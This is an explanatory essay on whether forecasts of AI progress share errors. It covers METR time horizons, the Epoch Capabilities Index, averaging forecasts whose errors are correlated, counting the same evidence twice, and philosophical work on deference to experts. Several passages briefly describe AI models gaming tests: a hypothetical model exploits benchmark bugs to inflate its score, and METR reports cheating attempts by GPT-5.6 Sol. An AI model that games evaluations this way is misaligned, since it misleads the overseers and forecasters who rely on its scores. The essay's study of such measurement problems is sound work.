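# Are forecasts of AI progress independent? Shared benchmarks, laboratory announcements and correlated error

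## What does it mean for two forecasts of AI progress to be independent?

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Some forecasts cover only the next few months, such as the best score on a particular test by the end of the year. The ones that get the most attention concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of the work people do with their minds. For these, forecasters usually give the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. If ten forecasters name roughly the same year, a reader can reasonably trust it more than if only one had named it, but how much more depends on whether all ten could have made the same mistake.

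### The main kinds of forecast

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, sort the field in much the way that follows. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose; its human authors directed and checked it.)

Expert surveys collect many AI researchers' answers to the same question and report the median. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047; in a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month, along with a group of superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Researchers know the technology at first hand, but they have no track record of forecasting AGI, and their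 answers vary a lot with the wording of the question.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from many people, score them once the outcome is known, and publish a combined figure. The Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A platform has to specify exactly what would count as AGI so that the question can be settled later. Sarma and colleagues think this narrows what is being forecast and probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

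Trend extrapolations fit a curve to past values of something measurable and extend it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. In an article for METR, a researcher who co-wrote its original paper estimates that this length doubles every six to seven months over the long run, which would lead to month-long tasks in 2030. The method assumes that the trend continues, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

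Structural models calculate a date from assumptions about causes, such as how fast computing power grows, how much of it human-level performance needs, and how far AI speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report compared the computing power available for training with estimates of what the brain uses, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. A newer model from the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The assumptions in these models are explicit and therefore easy to dispute, but modest changes to them can move the forecast by decades.

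In practice, the kinds overlap. The AI Futures model uses METR's trend as an input, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel to forecast METR's figure directly.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November that covers chip design, law, finance and biology, among other fields. The best model scored 12%. Scores this low tend to rise. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them.

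A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. With two parameters, the curve can take this form:

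p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the AI's chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI works. When an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

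When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the model's horizon at 80% success as 3 hours and 6 minutes. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

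The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). This lets Epoch compare models released years apart, even after individual benchmarks have saturated. A score means little without others to compare it with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record of 174. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch has also changed the statistics behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so values from different editions may not be strictly comparable.

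### Independence is about errors

Two forecasts are independent if their errors are unrelated: once the outcome is in, the error of one says nothing about the error of the other. In symbols, let T be the year in which the event happens, and let the forecasts be T + e₁ and T + e₂. They are independent if

P(e₁ | e₂, T) = P(e₁ | T)

The condition on T matters because two excellent forecasters will nearly always name similar years, since both are close to the truth. The concern is that their errors may be related. Statisticians express how strongly two sets of errors move together as a correlation, ρ. In the cases that matter here, ρ runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical up to scale), and the higher it is, the less a second forecast adds to the first. Nobody can yet compute ρ for forecasts of AGI, because AGI has no agreed arrival date to measure errors from. For now, one has to judge it from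 how the forecasters got their answers.

Suppose two forecasters, Asha and Ben, are forecasting when an AI will be able to take over a certain programming job. Both think this will happen when the best score on some benchmark reaches 90%. The score was 30% in 2025 and is 50% in 2026. Asha expects it to keep rising by 20 points a year, so she forecasts 2028. Ben expects the pace to halve, so he forecasts 2030.

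Suppose that 10 of the 50 points are spurious because the model exploited bugs in the test. The true score is 40%, and the true rise was 10 points. With the correct score, Asha would have forecast 2031 and Ben, still halving the pace, 2036. Although they disagreed, the same inflated score made both forecasts earlier, Asha's by three years and Ben's by six. If an AI first does the job in 2033, anyone who learns that Asha's forecast was too early has good reason to suspect that Ben's was too.

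Suppose Ben instead ignores the benchmark and works from records of how much programming firms still pay people to do, and he too arrives at 2028. The bad score no longer affects his forecast, so his agreement with Asha is now some evidence for that date. If the date is wrong, two separate mistakes must have produced the same year. The distance between two dates is therefore a poor guide to independence. The first two forecasts differed even though both depended on the bad score, and these two match even though they don't share that source of error.

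Such spurious points are plausible. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. In March, METR had corrected a statistical mistake that affected its published horizons. Every forecaster who had used the old values had inherited that mistake, whatever they concluded.

"Independent" has other meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse. METR called its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol independent, meaning that an outside body carried it out, although OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models "independent" approaches, by which they seem to mean different methods, and for that reason they treat the common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. They also cite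 an "independent" European assessment that they describe as reviewing the same evidence. Using an outside body or a different method may well make errors less alike, but doesn't guarantee it.

### How forecasts come to share errors

Errors become related when forecasters use the same data, read their data in the same way, or copy one another.

Shared data is easiest to miss when the same numbers appear under several names. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its figures directly from METR, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Ramez Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other famous charts of a coming AI takeoff also often use METR's concept and data set. Even METR's 50% and 80% horizons are not fully separate estimates, since both come from one fitted curve.

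Forecasters with quite different data can still go wrong together if they interpret it alike. Take the assumption that success on automatically scored tests carries over to ordinary work. Naam argues that it fails badly: figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he says, show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the extrapolations imply. If he is right, everyone who made the assumption is too early, and it makes no difference which benchmark they started from. (Real-world figures have a weakness of their own, since staff choose which tasks to hand over.)

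The shape of the curve is another such choice. The METR author quoted above points out that the AI Futures model has a parameter for how fast the growth of time horizons will speed up, that there is little data on it, and that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the automated coder between 2028 and 2050. Two people with identical data can therefore reach dates 22 years apart by choosing different values for it. If they use the same value, they will share any error in it even when the rest of their data differs.

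Copying, or deference, means adopting or moving towards another person's forecast because of who holds it. This can be sensible if the other person knows more. It then improves the copier's forecast but gives nobody else new evidence, so an observer who counts both forecasts counts the same evidence twice.

The difference between learning from a source and deferring to it can be small. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. Its central estimate, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi wrote that the report "updated many towards shorter timelines". But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most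 informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who changed their timelines in response were therefore relying largely on METR's judgement, and an error in that judgement would push all their forecasts in the same direction.

Companies may defer to each other when deciding how much to invest. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the huge investment in AI as separate confirmation of forecasts with early dates. The firms that spend the most are often the ones that publish the most aggressive forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they fear a rival will develop advanced AI first.

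### Different things called AGI

All of this supposes that the two forecasters are predicting the same event. Forecasts of AGI often are not.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence: machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | The platform's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | about 2033 |
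| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The forecasts in the first two rows come from one survey but are 69 years apart. Most of that gap must come from differences in what the researchers were asked, rather than in how optimistic they were about the technology. Some of the 17-year gap between Metaculus and the expert panel probably also exists because the Metaculus target is easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, since a capability can exist for years before it changes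 the economy.

Matching dates can also mislead. The table lists 2047 for both the 2023 researchers and the superforecasters. The researchers gave a 50% chance that their target event would happen by then. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that theirs would happen before 2100, with 2047 as the midpoint if it did. One person who held both of the superforecasters' median answers would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2047 and would reach 50% some years later. The targets also differ, and the definition can vary even within one publication. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the post's main text.

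Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A difference in definition also does not make two forecasts independent. If one person predicts when the automated coder will arrive and another predicts when all labour will be automated, and both extend METR's curve, a flaw in the curve will throw off both dates.

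## How much does one more forecast add when errors are shared?

Two forecasts that extend the same curve are usually more informative than one, but less informative than two forecasts made from separate data.

### Averaging forecasts with correlated errors

Suppose n forecasters each predict the year of the same event. Forecaster i predicts T + eᵢ, where T is the true year and eᵢ is that forecaster's error. Assume for now that each error has mean zero and variance σ² (so σ is the typical size of an error), and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Any two errors then have covariance ρσ².

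The error of the average forecast is (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. To get its variance, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances and divide by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula is easier to understand if each error is split into a common part, which is the same in every forecast and has variance ρσ², and a private part, which has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging tends to cancel the private parts, because some make a forecast too early and others make one too late, but it leaves the common part unchanged.

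The average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasts, meaning the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as accurate:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.5, any number of forecasters are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The table shows the results for 20 forecasters whose individual errors are typically 10 years.

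| ρ | Effective number of forecasts | Ceiling, however many join | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none | 2.2 years |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5 | 4.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 7.2 years |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few forecasts. At ρ = 0.5, the second forecast raises the effective number of forecasts from 1 to 1.33, the third raises it to 1.5, and the 21st adds only about 0.004. Changing the weights does not help when all forecasters have the same error variance and the same correlations, because the plain average is then already the best weighted average.

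Clemen and Winkler studied this problem for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They modeled the sources' errors with a joint probability distribution, paying special attention to the normal case. They found that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and noted that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. A follow-up in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), offered an intuition for their result, described in the subtitle as "surprising".

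Nobody knows which row of the table applies to AGI forecasts, although researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the middle row, 20 forecasts provide only about as much information as four independent ones.

### What averaging cannot remove

The spread among the 20 dates reflects only the forecasts' individual errors, which have variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared error moves all the dates together and leaves the spread unchanged, so a reader who sees only the dates cannot tell from a narrow spread that they are accurate.

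With σ at 10 years and ρ at 0.5, the dates will typically have a standard deviation of about 7.1 years. A reader who assumes independence will divide this by √20 and estimate the average's typical error at about 1.6 years, when it is actually 7.2 years. Raising ρ widens this gap because the average becomes less accurate while the forecasters appear to agree more closely.

So far the errors have had a mean of zero. Suppose now that, on top of these errors, every forecaster is too early by the same b years. The mean squared error of the average is then:

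b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging more forecasts does not reduce their shared bias, b, because the b² term is not divided by the number of forecasters, n. If b is 5 years, σ is 10 years and ρ is 0, the typical error is 11.2 years for one forecaster, 5.5 for the average of 20, and 5 for the average of a million.

Whether forecasts are all five years early because of a standing bias or because a shared error happened to fall that way matters little for a single event, but it matters over many questions. If a group has repeatedly been about five years early, a reader can add five years to its next date. No such correction is possible if the group's shared error points in a different direction each time.

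Shared biases can come from funding as well as from data. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, an article about how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the research sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the research sponsored by drug companies. The gap may not all be bias, since the companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs. But reading more company-sponsored studies would not correct whatever part of it is bias.

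### Twenty forecasts from two sources

In practice, some pairs of forecasters share more error than others. Suppose ten of the 20 forecasters extend METR's time-horizon curve and the other ten work from the growth of computing power. Suppose also that their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and zero between groups.

Each group of ten is worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent forecasts, so the 20 together are worth about 3.6. (The general formula gives the same answer if ρ stands for the average correlation over all pairs, here about 0.24.)

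If a 21st forecaster joins and also extends METR's curve, her group grows from ten members to eleven and its effective number rises by 0.015. If she instead uses evidence that neither group has used, such as records of how much firms still pay people to write software, and her errors are unrelated to theirs, she adds one whole forecast and the total effective number rises from 3.6 to 4.6. This is about 66 times what she would have added by extending the curve, even though she is no more accurate than anyone else.

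To get the full benefit of her forecast, the reader has to give it about 22% of the weight. A plain average of the 21 dates gives it less than 5%, and the effective number rises only to about 4.0.

The size of the groups matters too. If 18 people had extended METR's curve and two had worked from computing power, the plain average of the 20 forecasts would be worth only 2.3 independent ones, because the larger group's shared error would dominate the average. If each person had adopted the date their source implied, the correlation within each group would be 1, so two groups of ten would be worth two independent forecasts, and adding one from a third source would make three.

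Zero correlation between the groups is a generous assumption. The people who extend the curve and the people who study computing power may both believe, for instance, that success on automatically scored tests carries over to ordinary work. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2 as a result, the 20 forecasts would be equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasts instead of 3.6.

### Counting one result three times

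Many forecasts are probabilities rather than dates, and a reader may use them to update a probability of her own. Suppose she is considering the hypothesis that the automated coder will arrive by the end of 2028. She starts at 20%, which is odds of 1:4. Then a new benchmark result comes out, and she judges that it was four times as likely to occur if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. This factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem she multiplies her odds by it:

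1/4 × 4 = 1, which is odds of 1:1, or 50%

Over the next week she reads a research note, a newsletter and a long social media post. The three authors all say that they have become more confident about 2028, and all three had the same benchmark result in mind. If she hadn't seen the result herself and treated the three pieces as separate evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, she would get:

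1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, which is odds of 16:1, or about 94%

The right answer is still 50%. Once she has counted the result through the research note, the newsletter's reaction to it is equally likely whether or not the automated coder arrives by 2028, so the reaction has a likelihood ratio of 1. Counting the same result more than once can also make her too sceptical. A disappointing result with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should lower her probability from 20% to about 6%, but counting it three times would lower it to 0.4%.

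Her multiplication is correct. If the three authors had run separate tests with unrelated errors, 94% would be the right answer, even if none of them had put the probability above 50%. So being more confident than everyone she read doesn't prove that she made a mistake. Whether she did depends on what evidence the three authors used.

Usually the truth will be somewhere in between. Suppose each author also had a little private evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The benchmark result should go in once and the private evidence three times:

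1/4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4, or about 77%

If she counted the benchmark result once for each author, she would get 98%. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a decision theory paper, deals with the general problem of experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

### Does a person who relies on others add evidence?

The forecasters in this example had all looked at the result themselves. Forecasters often rely on someone else's conclusion instead, and philosophers disagree about how much such a forecast adds for a person who has already heard that conclusion.

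Goldman asks whether a layperson should give more credence to one of two rival experts because most other experts agree with that one. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, yet it would be odd to become more confident in their shared opinions as the number of followers grew.

Goldman explains this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the hypothesis, X the person who believed it first, and Y someone who agrees. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is a product of two fractions:

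[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

The left fraction is the weight of X's belief alone, and the right fraction is what Y's belief adds. A blind follower always agrees with X, whether H is true or false, so the right fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time but is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

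Y does add something if he is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false. Goldman mentions two ways this could happen. Y might have evidence of his own, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or he might hear X's reasons, think of objections that X had missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. Goldman objects to assuming independence by default, since people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, but he doesn't claim that people who learn from one another should always count as one. He concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

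In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that the principle behind this is false in general. Alves and Posselt describe his main example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview. Several sensible people believe a forecast of cold weather only because a certain meteorologist made it. They would repeat his forecast whether it was true or false, which makes them non-discriminating reflectors. But they trust him because they know his record. They may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are poor meteorologists themselves, so a stranger who learns that they follow him has more reason to believe that it will be cold.

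A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all AI modellers are good and answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do no better than a coin toss. A reader who can't tell them apart starts at 50% on some question and should move to 70% when a modeller answers yes. Then she learns that Y has adopted this modeller's answer. Y knows nothing about AI but can always recognise a good modeller and follows only good ones. The reader should now move to 90%, even though Y has no evidence about the question itself.

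I would be tempted to call this a refutation of Goldman, but his own formula gives the same result.

If the modeller answered yes and the true answer is no, he is probably one of the bad ones, so Y probably didn't follow him. Y is therefore almost four times as likely to agree with the modeller when he is right as when he is wrong. But if the reader already knew that the modeller was good, she was at 90% before hearing about Y, and Y adds nothing. More people like Y couldn't take her past 90% either, because they can only vouch for the modeller, and even a good modeller is wrong one time in ten.

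Jennifer Lackey (2013) also thinks that the number of people who agree can matter even if their beliefs aren't independent. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad might have double-checked the answer, or at least satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic. In what Lackey calls autonomous dependence, Chad relies entirely on Beth but assesses her reliability, watches for signs that she is wrong, and compares her answer with what he already believes. Lackey thinks his agreement then makes the answer more credible. She agrees that he adds nothing if he merely parrots Beth, but attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence.

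Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people use the same method to tell the sex of a chicken, and the method is right 90% of the time and never misapplied. When they all judge that a chicken is male, an observer should be 90% confident, just as she should be if only one of them had judged it. In Barnett's view, the value of agreement depends on whether the observer could have predicted it in advance. If she could be certain that the second person would agree with the first, his agreement gives her no further evidence. Likewise, twenty analysts forecasting AI progress who all fit the same curve to the same published data will get the same date, so their forecasts count as one even if the analysts have never met and none of them deferred to anyone.

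Barnett's test also explains why Lackey's careful copier adds something. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, or 83% of the time. If Chad copies her blindly, their agreement leaves that chance unchanged. If he solves the problem separately and is as accurate as she is, their agreement raises it to 96%. Suppose instead that he copies her but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake. Out of every 12 answers, Beth gets ten right and two wrong, and Chad corrects one of the two. They agree on 11 answers, of which ten are right, or about 91%, so his checking adds a good deal, though less than a separate attempt would.

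If Chad only vets Beth, an observer who doesn't know how the vetting turned out learns from his agreement that he found her reliable. His agreement adds nothing if the observer already knows the result. Barnett points out that Chad's good opinion of Beth would be just as informative if he were ill on the day of the exam and never copied anything.

Less dependence does not always make a group more reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. The proof assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. But dependent experts agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement occurs when the hypothesis is false. If instead the groups are equally likely to agree when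 it is false, agreement among the dependent experts is better evidence. Wright argues that comparing the groups requires knowing how the experts influence each other. Two experts who explain their reasoning to each other may rule out errors that neither would have caught alone.

The variance formula shows the same trade-off. Discussion that makes forecasters think more alike improves their average only if it reduces their individual errors enough to offset the higher correlation. For example, if 20 forecasters have typical errors of 10 years and a correlation of 0.2, their average has a typical error of 4.9 years. If discussion reduces their individual errors to 8 years but raises the correlation to 0.5, the average gets worse, with a typical error of 5.8 years, even though every forecaster has improved. If discussion instead reduces individual errors to 6 years, with the correlation still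 at 0.5, the typical error of the average falls to 4.3 years.

### A forecaster who checks the benchmark first

In the earlier example, Asha forecast 2028 from a benchmark score that was 10 points too high because the model had exploited bugs in the test. Suppose another forecaster, Carla, reads a sample of the model's transcripts to look for exploits before using the same score. She finds none and also forecasts 2028. How much should Carla's forecast add for a reader who has already seen Asha's?

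On Goldman's account, the answer depends on what Carla would have done if she had found a problem with the score. If she would have used it anyway, perhaps with a footnote, her check doesn't affect her date and her agreement with Asha adds nothing. If she would have corrected or dropped it, she was more likely to agree with Asha if the score was sound than if it wasn't, so her agreement is evidence. Coady and Lackey would add that it is enough for Carla to be able to tell a good benchmark from a bad one, and that she needs no separate evidence about when AI will be able to do the job.

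Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that exploits have inflated the score. Carla's check would catch this half the time, and she never raises a false alarm. Since she went ahead and used the score, the reader should lower the 30% to about 18%:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

Checks can share errors just as forecasts can. A second checker who was as good as Carla, and whose misses were unrelated to hers, would lower the figure from 18% to about 10%. But if he ran the same search on the same transcripts, he would miss whatever she missed, and the figure would stay at 18%. In the example, the score was inflated and Carla's check missed it, so repeating her check would have falsely reassured the reader.

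Carla's check also makes Asha's forecast more credible, although Asha checked nothing. The check gives the reader more reason to trust the score, and this supports every forecast that uses it. The reader would have learned just as much if Carla had published the check without a forecast, as with Chad's opinion of Beth. A reader would therefore be counting the same evidence twice if they became more confident in the benchmark because Carla checked it, and then raised their confidence in 2028 again because she agrees with Asha.

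Reading transcripts would also miss some errors. It would not have uncovered the statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, because the mistake was in the analysis rather than in the models' behaviour. And it doesn't test Asha and Carla's shared assumption that an AI that scores 90% can take over the job. If that assumption is wrong, both their dates are wrong, however carefully Carla read the transcripts. To test it, she would need evidence about the job itself, such as the payroll records Ben used.

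## Which measurements do the published forecasts rest on?

A check like Carla's is more useful if many forecasts use the score she checked. Readers can find out what a forecast uses in a few minutes if the forecaster names a single data series, but they cannot find out if only a median has been published.

### Ten forecasts and their inputs

One of the easiest forecasts to trace appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write there that if the current trend holds, AI could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. They present a lot of internal data from Anthropic, such as the share of the company's code that its model Claude writes, but the 2027 date doesn't depend on any of it. It comes from METR's time horizons, which they give as about four minutes for a Claude model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours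 a year after that. They put the doubling time at roughly four months. Three more doublings would turn 12 hours into 96 by March 2027, a little over two working weeks. (Favaro and Clark describe these as tasks that AI can "reliably" complete, although their own footnote gives the success rate as 50%.)

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task the models complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI also fitted a curve to METR's 80% horizons, the same measure for software tasks, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI says its cyber curve is not a prediction, but the curve is included here because it provides a starting value and a doubling time, which are all a simple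 extrapolation needs.

In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research compress years of progress into months or less. They think that within two years AI could automate most research projects that take people months, according to the Korean news article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, cites benchmark trends and other evidence, along with reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research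 tasks that would take its staff days.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already published a forecast in May. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark says he reached this view by looking at "all the publicly available information".

Two slower forecasts rest on different grounds. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. The interval is so wide mainly because informed people disagree so much, and he suggests that blending the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable approach. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. He thinks benchmarks are less informative about progress than most people with early dates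 believe.

| Forecaster | What is forecast, and when | Stated inputs | Who produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR researcher | Month-long tasks in 2030 | Time horizons | METR |
| AISI | No date; task length doubles every 4.2 months (software) or 4.7 months (cyber) | 80% time horizons; AISI's cyber tasks | METR; AISI |
| Anthropic | Tasks that take a person weeks, in 2027 | Time horizons | METR |
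| Clark | AI that can build its successor unaided, at least 60% by the end of 2028 | Public information | Many organisations |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder; one of its three forecasters gives 60% by January 2030 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Time horizons; how much AI speeds up programmers; company revenue; ECI | METR; Anthropic's staff surveys, a METR study and a private estimate (basis undisclosed); AI companies; Epoch AI |
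| September 2026 paper | Most months-long AI research projects automated within two years | Share and length of research tasks that AI completes; benchmark trends | Anthropic and OpenAI; benchmark makers |
| AI Impacts survey, run in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025 | High-level machine intelligence, median 2047 | Undisclosed | Each respondent |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, about 2033 | Undisclosed | Each forecaster |
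| Toby Ord | Transformative AI, median 2038 | Other people's forecasts | Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil, surveys of researchers and others |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work, median 2045 | A judgement that benchmarks are a weak guide to real work | Erdil |

"Undisclosed" here means the published median doesn't show what the forecasters relied on. Some may have studied METR's data closely, and others may have answered from a general impression of the field.

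### What would change if a source disappeared

Suppose METR withdrew its whole series of time horizons because it found a serious fault, Epoch AI withdrew the ECI, or everyone decided to ignore the figures that AI companies publish about their own work.

| Withdrawn source | Forecasts that would have to change | Forecasts that probably would |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | 4: METR researcher, AISI, Anthropic, AI Futures Project | 2: Clark, September 2026 paper |
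| ECI | 1: AI Futures Project | None |
| AI companies' own figures | 2: AI Futures Project, September 2026 paper | 1: Clark |

METR's series matters most on this count, but the four forecasts that use it would be affected differently without it. The METR researcher and Anthropic would have no date. AISI would lose its figure for software but keep the one for cyber tasks. The AI Futures Project would lose one of its three methods, but its forecast might barely change because all three give much the same date. The ECI appears only in the AI Futures Project's row, where it helps relate capability to revenue.

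Anthropic could still support its 2027 date without the companies' own figures, even though it is a company itself and fills most of its article with them. Some people who don't forecast early dates would also lose evidence if those figures were excluded. Naam would lose some of his best, because his case against the time-horizon charts draws on figures from inside OpenAI and Google.

None of the three withdrawals would affect the AI Impacts survey, because its respondents answered in 2023, two years before METR published its first time horizons. That timing also makes their answers out of date, so being unaffected is not a point in the survey's favour. Nobody can say what would happen to the Metaculus date. Ord's forecast would change only if the people he draws on changed theirs, so a reader who counts it alongside Kokotajlo's and Erdil's is partly counting those two twice.

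The same inputs reach a wider audience through summaries. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review by a careers organisation, has AI revenue as its first exhibit and METR's graph as its second. (A later exhibit covers AI's continuing trouble with running a business.)

If METR withdrew its series, some of its findings would still have support, because other groups have measured something similar. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also uses its own cyber tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and had experts estimate the times for the rest. A bug in one of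 METR's software tasks would therefore not affect either group's results.

I still hesitate to call them independent of METR. All three groups rank tasks by how long they take people and then fit an exponential curve, so if human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI, all three are wrong in the same way. AISI acknowledges that AI does poorly on some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Its estimate of the doubling time also fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months three months later.

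### Why shared data don't force a shared date

Anyone who extrapolates METR's series still has to choose which years to fit, what shape of curve to use and what task length to treat as the threshold.

The choice of doubling time makes little difference to Anthropic's forecast because the target is close. If the horizon had gone back to doubling every seven months, as it did earlier, it would still have reached 96 hours in December 2027.

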